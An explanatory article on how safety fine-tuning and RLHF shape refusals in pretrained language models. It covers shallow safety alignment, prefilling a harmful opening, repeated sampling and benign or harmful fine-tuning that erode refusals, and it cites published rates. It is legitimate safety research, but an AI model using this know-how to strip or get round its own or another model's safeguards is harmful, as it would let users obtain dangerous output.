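# How well safety fine-tuning restricts pretrained language models, and what is publicly known about RLHF checkpoints

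## How a base model becomes a chat model

Developers first train a base model to predict text, and the model picks up most of its knowledge in the process. All later training is called post-training. It turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users, follows instructions and declines some requests. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that aims to make the model refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. The reliability of these refusals depends on how post-training affects the model's underlying abilities.

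### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining starts with a randomly initialised network and trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note that this reinforces every token equally, good or bad, and that the resulting model continues text instead of following instructions. A base model given a question may answer it, or it may write more questions in the same style, because text such as exam papers often follows one question with another.

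Careful prompting can give a base model some of the improvement that post-training delivers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the standard pipeline, compared the base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its tuned version. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when the researchers put a few worked examples in front of each request to GPT-3.

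The distinction between base and chat models has since become less clear. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. In their recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a tenth of the midtraining data consists of records of AI agents at work, already in chat format. A "base" checkpoint saved after such a stage has been trained on a good deal of assistant behaviour.

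Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer gathers prompts with good responses and continues the same next-token training, but computes the loss only on the response tokens. If some of the example responses are refusals, the model starts learning to refuse at this stage. InstructGPT's SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. A current set can be several hundred times larger. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of an Amazon post-training run, describes an SFT set of nine million examples, many of them written by other companies' models.

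### Reward models and RLHF

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the next stage uses comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then trained a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred responses higher scores. By the usual convention, if one response scores d points above another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), so a gap of 6 points means 99.75%. These predictions are rough. OpenAI's reward models matched the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data about 72% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

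In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The most common algorithm has been PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits the size of each adjustment. If training pursued the score alone, the model could drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty on distance from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The objective, for a given prompt, is to maximise

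E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete response. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to y after x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. r(x, y) is the reward, and E is the average over responses produced by the model being trained. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses, and it measures how far π has moved from π_ref. β sets how much weight this divergence gets relative to the reward, so the larger β is, the closer the model stays to the reference.

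This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The ideal policy, π*, gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e raised to the reward over β and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

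### A worked example: compliance and refusal

Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time, and the reward model scores every refusal 6 points above every compliant answer. That gap is realistic. When Chang and colleagues ran an open reward model on three public preference datasets, chosen responses outscored rejected ones by roughly 4 to 7 points on average.

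The formula multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(6/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is about 403. Refusal then has a weight of 0.4 × 403 ≈ 161, compared with 0.6 for compliance, so the probability of compliance falls to 0.6/162, or about 0.4%. With β = 3, the multiplier is only 7.4, and the probability of compliance falls only to about 17%, even though the reward model assigns a probability close to 1 that people prefer the refusal.

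| β | Odds of refusal multiplied by | Compliance at the optimum | About one compliant response in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 | 16.9% | 6 |
| 1 | 403 | 0.37% | 270 |
| 0.5 | 162,755 | 0.0009% | 108,500 |

No positive value of β brings compliance to zero, because the optimum reweights the reference model's behaviours without erasing any of them. Responses that earn the same reward keep their relative proportions, so if the reference model gave one compliant answer twice as often as another with the same reward, the optimum does too. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, accordingly describes the effect as a tilt of the reference model towards high reward.

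The formula describes whole responses and doesn't specify where in a response the change occurs. In what researchers call shallow safety alignment, the change is mainly in the first few tokens. A positive probability can also be negligible. Developers often set β far below 1; *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, used 0.001 in runs on school mathematics problems. If training matched the formula exactly, such a β would make low-reward responses so rare that nobody would ever see one. Where they do persist in practice, much of the reason must be that real training falls short of the formula.

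### DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves an ordinary classification loss on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO needs no sampling during training and has a much simpler setup. Its ideal solution is the same π*, so the arithmetic in the example also applies to DPO.

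Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that the final answer matches the known one or that the program passes its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats RLHF and RLVR as one objective with two sources of reward. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. It contributes to refusals only if someone writes a check for them.

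Chang and colleagues ran RLVR before RLHF, whereas textbook accounts put it after because it was developed later. Their pipeline starts with SFT, followed by RLVR on reasoning and then on code, then instruction following, three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. They put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and a short final stage gives the model less time to exploit it. RLHF was also the first stage to score final responses for harmful content. However, their benchmarks do not test refusals, so the published results cannot show how much RLHF changed refusal behavior.

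### Where developers save checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in training. Developers save one at the end of each stage because the next stage starts from it. RLHF also needs a frozen copy of its starting model to compute the KL penalty.

Developers also save checkpoints within a stage so that they can choose among them. Chang and colleagues saved one every 100 steps of SFT and scored each on held-out tests. The training loss kept falling until the run ended at step 7,112, but the scores levelled off during the first third, and the team took the checkpoint from step 3,799 into the next stage. A checkpoint can also serve as a restart point. In the coding stage, many responses were hitting the length limit at step 23, so the team doubled the limit and resumed from there. Singhal and colleagues applied identical SFT to midtraining checkpoints from 100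 to 500 billion tokens to see how much each had gained.

The model released to users is one checkpoint chosen from a long series. Most of the series stays private, though a few developers have released parts of theirs. Chang and colleagues point out that every training stage updates the same parameters, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved.

### How real training departs from the optimum

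Some runs stop because the budget runs out. Chang and colleagues ended their instruction-following stage while the reward was still rising. Korbak and colleagues note that even with unlimited time, the network might be unable to represent the optimal policy π* exactly. PPO and related algorithms also only approximate the objective.

Sampling is a further obstacle. The model learns only from responses it produces, so the pressure against a behaviour weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), now a common successor to PPO, scores each response against others to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt in their RLHF stage. Once compliance falls to 0.4%, about 98 in every 100 groups of five contain no compliant response, and those groups offer no direct comparison between complying and refusing.

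Real runs can also err in the opposite direction. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that are either 1 or 0. As β shrinks, the ideal solution approaches the base model restricted to its valid outputs, with all their variety. A network that cannot represent that distribution tends to concentrate on a few valid outputs instead. Dymetman demonstrated this in a toy model, but it fits reports that models do better on single attempts after RLVR and produce less variety over many.

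Many current RLVR runs use no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because the reference model would not fit in memory on two GPUs alongside the model being trained. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also omits it, and Chang and colleagues set it to zero for reasoning. The practice is not universal. In the small from-scratch experiments of *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse.

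When β = 0, the formula for π* no longer applies and the objective does not refer to the starting model. Any mixture of top-scoring responses is then equally good, even one that always gives the same response. Clipping still limits each update, but not the total change over thousands of updates. The argument that no behaviour disappears therefore loses its mathematical support. Training might remove harmful behaviours entirely, but training on mathematics might also weaken refusals the model learned in an earlier stage.

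### Three meanings of "controllable"

Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities, which they call crucial to building "controllable" systems. Whether a model is controllable involves at least three questions, and people often treat evidence on one as evidence on another.

When users try to get past the restrictions through their inputs, the weights stay fixed and only the prompt varies. The optimum is defined separately for each prompt, so the 0.4% in the example applies only to one wording of one request. A different wording has its own reference probabilities and reward gap, and the reward model may never have scored anything like it. Even with the same wording, the model would comply about once in 270 attempts.

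Further training changes the weights themselves, and under the formula it can exactly reverse the restriction. If the tuned model with β = 1 becomes the new reference and compliance is rewarded by 6 points, the optimum is again 60% compliance. How much data and computing this takes with a real network has to be measured by experiment.

There is good but uneven evidence that developers can steer a model through fine-tuning. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% versus 41%), and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These results are poor evidence that restrictions will last, because a model that its developer can easily change through training may be just as easy for someone else to change.

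### Which model, and who holds the weights

To learn what safety training did, researchers need a version of the model without it. This can be a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse, or a helpful-only model, which has been trained to be useful but not to refuse and which developers keep for testing. When a base model gives a poor answer to a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or it may merely have continued the text in a useless direction. Using a helpful-only model removes that ambiguity, and comparing it with the chat model comes much closer to isolating the effect of safety training.

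Actual checkpoints do not always fit either description. During InstructGPT's training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first, even when the request was potentially harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. InstructGPT is therefore closer to a helpful-only model than one might expect from its reputation as an early safety success. The Amazon checkpoint just before RLHF also seems close to helpful-only, since no earlier stage had scored harmful content, though it may have learned some refusals from the millions of responses by other chat models in its training data.

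Which of the three questions matter most depends on how the model is released. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and users exchange text with the model over the internet. The developer can add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, and outsiders can train it further only if the developer sells that service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and modify the weights, and no one can recall the copies.

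Different teams can train the same base model into chat models that perform very differently. The developer of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model, published its own chat version, Prime Intellect used the same base to build INTELLECT-3, and Amazon used it to build Rufus-Air. On a test of following precise instructions, the developer's version scores 34%, INTELLECT-3 29% and Rufus-Air 77%. A full rebuild takes substantial compute, as Amazon's SFT stage alone took 64 eight-processor machines about 13 days. But neither Prime Intellect nor Amazon had to remove whatever restrictions the original developer trained into its chat version, because both started from the base model.

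## Measuring how much safety training changes a base model

When a developer releases both a base model and the chat model built on it, anyone can measure what post-training changed. They give both models the same request and partial answer, then compare the probabilities the models assign to the next token. Repeating this at every position shows where the two models differ. The first chat models that researchers examined this way for safety differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of the response. Some newer methods, especially those that train a model to reason before it answers, change much more of the response.

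### Per-token KL divergence

At position k of an answer, the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model is

KL_k = Σ_v π_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log( π_chat(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that, right after a harmful request, the chat model gives 96% probability to a token that opens a refusal and the base model gives it 10%. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is about 2.05 (using natural logarithms). If the chat model gives a later token 90% probability and the base model gives it 80%, the divergence is about 0.04.

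The KL penalty in RLHF is based on the sum of KL_k over all positions. When the chat model writes the answers itself, this sum equals, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. A developer who uses the penalty limits the total divergence, and the per-token curve shows how that total is distributed across positions.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) made this the standard measure of the depth of safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. They then computed KL_k along these answers between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later, a pattern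 they call shallow safety alignment.

The chat models would almost never write these harmful answers themselves, so the curve measures how differently the chat model behaves from the base model once a harmful answer is already under way. It is not literally a breakdown of the KL budget, although the paper describes it that way. Low divergence at later positions means that a chat model that got that far would continue much as the base model does. When the same team tested this directly, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful output was close to zero with no tokens of a harmful answer already in place, 42% with five tokens, and 57% with forty.

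A model can look safe in ordinary tests and still behave like this because the probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If training pushes the first factor to nearly zero, the whole product is nearly zero, even if every later factor keeps its pretrained value. Someone who only counts harmful answers to plain requests cannot distinguish this from training that lowered all the factors.

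### How far a refusal phrase goes

These models usually refused in the same few words. On the HEx-PHI instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase, let the models continue, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the results were harmful.

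| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied. On this benchmark, a base model given a five-word opening was therefore about as safe as a model that had gone through the developer's full safety process. Base models are trained on many examples of refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply. An apology alone works less well, presumably because someone who has only apologized could still comply.

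This experiment shows only that a shallow change would be enough. The evidence that safety training made such a change comes from the KL curves and from how the chat models behave after a harmful start.

### Why training settles on the opening

The demonstrations used for SFT partly explain this. People who write example refusals naturally refuse from the first word, rather than halfway through a harmful answer, so the model sees no examples of abandoning a harmful answer once it has begun.

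Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it trains only on sampled responses. If a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

A third explanation comes from *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the tendency of language models to continue whatever kind of text they are in. The paper calls this autoregressive consistency. After "I cannot help with", a base model can already predict most of the rest of a refusal, so training on those tokens changes the model little. In ordinary SFT, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that token.

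Lyu and colleagues prove this formally. If the base model gives every later token of the response a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to a change in the weights. They extend the argument from SFT to DPO, whose gradient splits into similar per-token terms.

They also measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, which is too low for the theorem to give a useful bound. Part of the proof bounds the squared sensitivity of the output probabilities to the raw scores by 2ε. This quantity can never exceed 1/4, so the bound is informative only when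 the model gives the next token a probability above 0.875. At a probability of 0.5, a token still gets half the maximum push. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The mechanism probably weakens learning at later positions but seems unlikely to stop it.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) that safety training changes the start of a response most because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger training signals, whereas a late token contributes only to its own prediction. They found that the divergence between Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version on HEx-PHI fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 some twenty tokens in.

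If late positions are inherently hard to train, any safety training should be shallow. If safety training is shallow because late refusal tokens are predictable and harmful openings never come up in training, then different training text should produce deeper changes. The second explanation looks more plausible, because pretraining teaches models to predict tokens deep into a document, and Qi and colleagues raised the divergence at later positions by adding examples in which the model begins a harmful answer and then refuses.

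### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training changes little is older than these measurements. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant. *LIMA* used 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in one consistent style, to test this.

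*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares a chat model with its base model by checking how the base model ranks each token in the chat model's answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "However" and "Here", along with words that open refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The facts in the answers mostly came at positions where the two models agreed. Some base models also performed as well as their chat versions when given a system prompt and three well-styled examples.

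Lin and colleagues plotted KL divergence by position about six months before Qi and colleagues did, and also found that it fell along the response. Lin's team used ordinary questions, so a falling curve does not by itself show that safety training is shallow. Any chat model whose opening words establish its style will produce such a curve, because the base model can use those words to predict the rest in the same style. The curves from Qi and colleagues are stronger evidence about safety because they were measured on harmful answers and the models' behaviour matched them.

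Later work has made the hypothesis more precise and narrowed it somewhat. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a chat model's behaviour they could reproduce by training only the last step of the base model, the matrix that turns its internal state into token scores. They trained this matrix to imitate the chat model's predictions.

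| Llama-2 model | Unsafe answers, 7B | Unsafe answers, 13B | School maths correct, 7B | School maths correct, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66% | 80% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base with new output matrix | 0% | 0% | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new matrix reproduced all the measured safety gain but only a little over half the mathematics gain. On a truthfulness test, it recovered nearly all the gain for the 7B model and two thirds for the 13B model. In one example, the modified model laid out its steps in the same orderly way as the chat model but added the numbers incorrectly.

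The safety result suggests that the base model's internal state already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, since the frozen layers could not have learned to do so. But the test was easy, because none of the benchmarks was designed to catch refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, where a crude distinction would fail. The same experiments show that learning an assistant's style does not make a model safe. When Chen and colleagues tuned the 7B base model using the *LIMA* approach, the share of its answers that were unsafe rose from 66% to 84%.

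Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, address a complaint that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". They define the complexity of a task T, at a performance level δ and given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : the program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }

Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, made from compressed training examples, small sets of added weights, or prompts. Some that performed strongly were only 151 kilobytes.

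The study also compared base models with post-trained checkpoints. Base models could perform strongly on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance. So pretraining can supply the ability, while post-training makes it much easier to reach. The study did not measure refusal, and it would be useful to know how short a program can install or remove a refusal.

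### The "wrapper" result

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment on what fine-tuning does to an ability that the model is supposed to stop using. Fine-tuning mostly added a small transformation, which the paper calls a wrapper, on top of the ability, rather than deleting the ability or favouring a different one.

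The researchers worked with small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had either written the algorithm into the weights or trained the model on artificial grammars. One model could count how often the symbol *a* occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s always differed from the number of *a*s by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a*s and adding a constant. It often learned to do this. Removing a few weights or neurons brought the old behaviour back. A simple linear probe could also still recover the old answer from inside the network. A little further training restored the old ability too, and the same happened in small models trained on children's stories.

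Jain and colleagues concluded that safety training might also make only shallow changes to a model, leaving its existing abilities intact. They argued by analogy from tasks they had chosen because a model could solve them by lightly adjusting an old ability, but counting symbols is very different from judging whether a request is harmful.

### How models represent refusal

Research on the internals of real chat models has since filled in part of the picture. A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long vector of numbers, called an activation. Researchers estimate a refusal direction by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

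r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews the work that followed from this idea. Arditi and others (2024) described refusal as a single such direction. Wollschläger and others (2025) found several independent directions that together form a cone, so the single direction is an approximation. Zhao and others (2025) reported that models can represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and Wu and others (2026) similarly separated recognition from execution. Du and others (2025) compared base and chat models and found that post-training had changed the refusal direction but left the representation of factual knowledge largely unchanged.

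That last finding fits the wrapper picture fairly well, and so does a 2024 study by Jain and others. The study attributed the failures of safety fine-tuning to the very small changes it makes in the network's feed-forward blocks (MLPs). Huang and others (2026) found that safety behaviour in Llama models is concentrated in about 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text.

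Most of these studies examined finished chat models, so they could not separate the effect of the training method from everything else the developer had done. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained three base models themselves, each in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on examples with written reasoning that justifies the decision to answer or refuse, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model or a reference model. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests, some of them disguised, that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

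| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

After plain SFT, Llama refused most of the harmless requests and still complied with a third of the harmful ones, as one would expect from a model that reacts to alarming words. Adding reasoning improved both rates in all three models.

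In every model, each method also moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions after plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after plain SFT and ORPO, but after training with reasoning it grew gradually through the network.

To find which parts of the model affected refusal, the researchers swapped activations between runs on different prompts and measured how refusal changed. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after plain SFT. After SFT with reasoning it was an MLP block, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many. But in Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effect after every training method.

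They also added the refusal direction to the activations while the model was running. Gemma's accuracy on a knowledge test hardly changed, as one would expect if refusal were a wrapper around the rest of the model. Llama's accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero in the plain SFT version at the strongest setting. This makes a cleanly separable wrapper less likely in Llama, but it does not prove that refusal and knowledge share the same machinery there, because a large enough change to the activations can break any network.

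These results show that the training method affects how a model carries out refusal. The comparison is less controlled for ORPO, which needs pairs of responses and so used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues measured depth across layers and components of the network, whereas Qi's team measured it across positions in the response. A refusal mechanism spread across many layers could therefore still act only on the first few tokens.

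### Training that changes more of the response

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason before they answer, using reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning as well as safe final answers. The divergence between the models before and after this training stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low throughout responses to general prompts.

Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one starts from a working reasoning model and includes general prompts as a control. The difference therefore comes from safety training alone, not from everything that separates a base model from an assistant, and the results on general prompts show that the training did not simply change the model's predictions everywhere. However, the training first taught the model a fixed pattern for handling harmful requests, in which it assesses the request, identifies the intent,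 justifies its judgement, refuses and suggests something safe. Some of the sustained divergence may reflect this new layout.

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much the layout of a response can matter. A system prompt asks the models to write an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision, then the reply, and reinforcement learning improves the decision. The researchers compared the trained and untrained models under the same system prompt. The divergence spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Training had moved the safety change to a later and longer part of the response, but the reply still depended on what came just before it.

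They also compared the original chat model with and without the system prompt. The weights were identical, yet the predictions differed sharply from the first token and remained different throughout the response. The effect on safety varied much more. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of safe responses in multi-turn tests rose from 59.9% to 66.3% with one version of the prompt and to 60.5% with the other, and training then raised it above 90%. For Qwen3-8B, the prompts alone raised it from 46.1% to about 71%. A system prompt can therefore produce a large, sustained divergence without any safety training and with almost no gain in safety.

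### What KL divergence cannot show

KL divergence adds up differences over the whole vocabulary, so it counts a change in punctuation like any other change. Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that had a higher probability under the base model than under the chat model. Most were line breaks, brackets and other formatting, and few related to harm. The analysis paired the Llama-3.1 base model with a chat model from the earlier Llama-3 release, so some of the differences may come from the change of version. The comparison is reliable only when the chat model was trained from the base model it is compared with. It also needs the full next-token probabilities of both models, which outsiders can compute for open-weight models but usually not for hosted ones.

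The measure is also poor at distinguishing rare behaviour from absent behaviour. Suppose the base model gives a 50% probability to a token that begins compliance. If training cuts this to 0.1%, the divergence at that position is about 0.685. If training removes the token completely, it is 0.693. The difference between the two cases matters to a user who can ask many times, but the figures are nearly equal because the formula weights each token by its probability in the chat model, so tokens with very low probability there hardly count. Swapping the two models in the formula would give a divergence of 2.8 in the first case and infinity in the second.

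KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ, but predictions can change a great deal while the abilities behind them stay intact. The small networks that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned gave new answers but still computed the old ones internally. Similarly, a chat model's predictions could differ from its base model's at every position of a harmful answer, yet a few more steps of training could restore the old behaviour. KL divergence can't show whether this would happen, so researchers have to test it by training the model further.

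## Testing whether restrictions survive further training

Hospitals and software companies that adopt a chat model often train it further on their own data. This can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, even when the data is harmless. Researchers check for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the one it started from, which many papers call the "base" even though it is already a chat model.

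### Ordinary fine-tuning for a new task

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes. Measured safety often changed a lot, but in no consistent direction. Many models improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others, so a developer who ran only one benchmark could have concluded either that a model had become safer or that it had become less safe.

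Studies that apply the same training to several models find losses more regularly. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 models refused less often, on average across seven benchmarks, after one pass through harmless training data. The largest drop was 64.5 percentage points. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) reports that training on 5,000 real customer support exchanges from a booking service reduced the average rate of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits. The loss was worst when the messages included personal information.

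Published fine-tunes vary more, presumably because their developers follow different recipes. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was safer than its starting model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight related models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points out of 100. One of the eight was the original base model, and excluding it reduces the average loss to 3.1 points. One fine-tune scored 6.2 points higher than the starting model. A similar set of Qwen models showed no average safety loss but refused more harmless requests.

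The effect of further training on safety also depends on the language of both the training data and the test. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless data translated into nine languages. Compliance with unsafe requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, and the increase did not show up in general ability scores.

Some of the disagreement may come from when studies measure safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small chat models on mathematics, science and reading tasks for five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes and then less common again. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as when they started. Task accuracy was usually highest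 at the end, so a developer would probably deploy the last checkpoint. A study that stops after one pass may be measuring refusals near their lowest point.

Harmful training data has a much more reliable effect: as Stanford HAI (2024) reported, brief harmful fine-tuning removed most refusals from 2023-era chat models.

### Why harmless data disturbs refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model on general instruction-following examples, sometimes updating all the weights and sometimes using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They measured harmful answers on HEx-PHI and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

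| Model and method | Harmful answers: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples | MMLU: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6% / 75% / 71% | 69% / 55% / 28% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6% / 2% / 45% | 69% / 68% / 65% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7% / 64% / 58% | 74% / 70% / 51% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7% / 5% / 9% | 74% / 74% / 72% |

Training on 100 harmless examples can undo most refusals. But the Llama model that lost its refusals also lost 14 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples it scored little better than guessing. Few developers would deploy a model in that state. With LoRA, 100 examples did not measurably weaken refusals, but more examples did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on medical questions.

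Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples were responsible. Earlier researchers had blamed training examples whose gradients conflict with safety, meaning that they push the weights in directions that undo it. When the team trained on the 100 examples with the least conflict, harmful answers still rose above 50%.

Their own account is that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this last step routing. To locate it, they measured how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a refusal. For each block of weights they computed

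F = average of g·gᵀ

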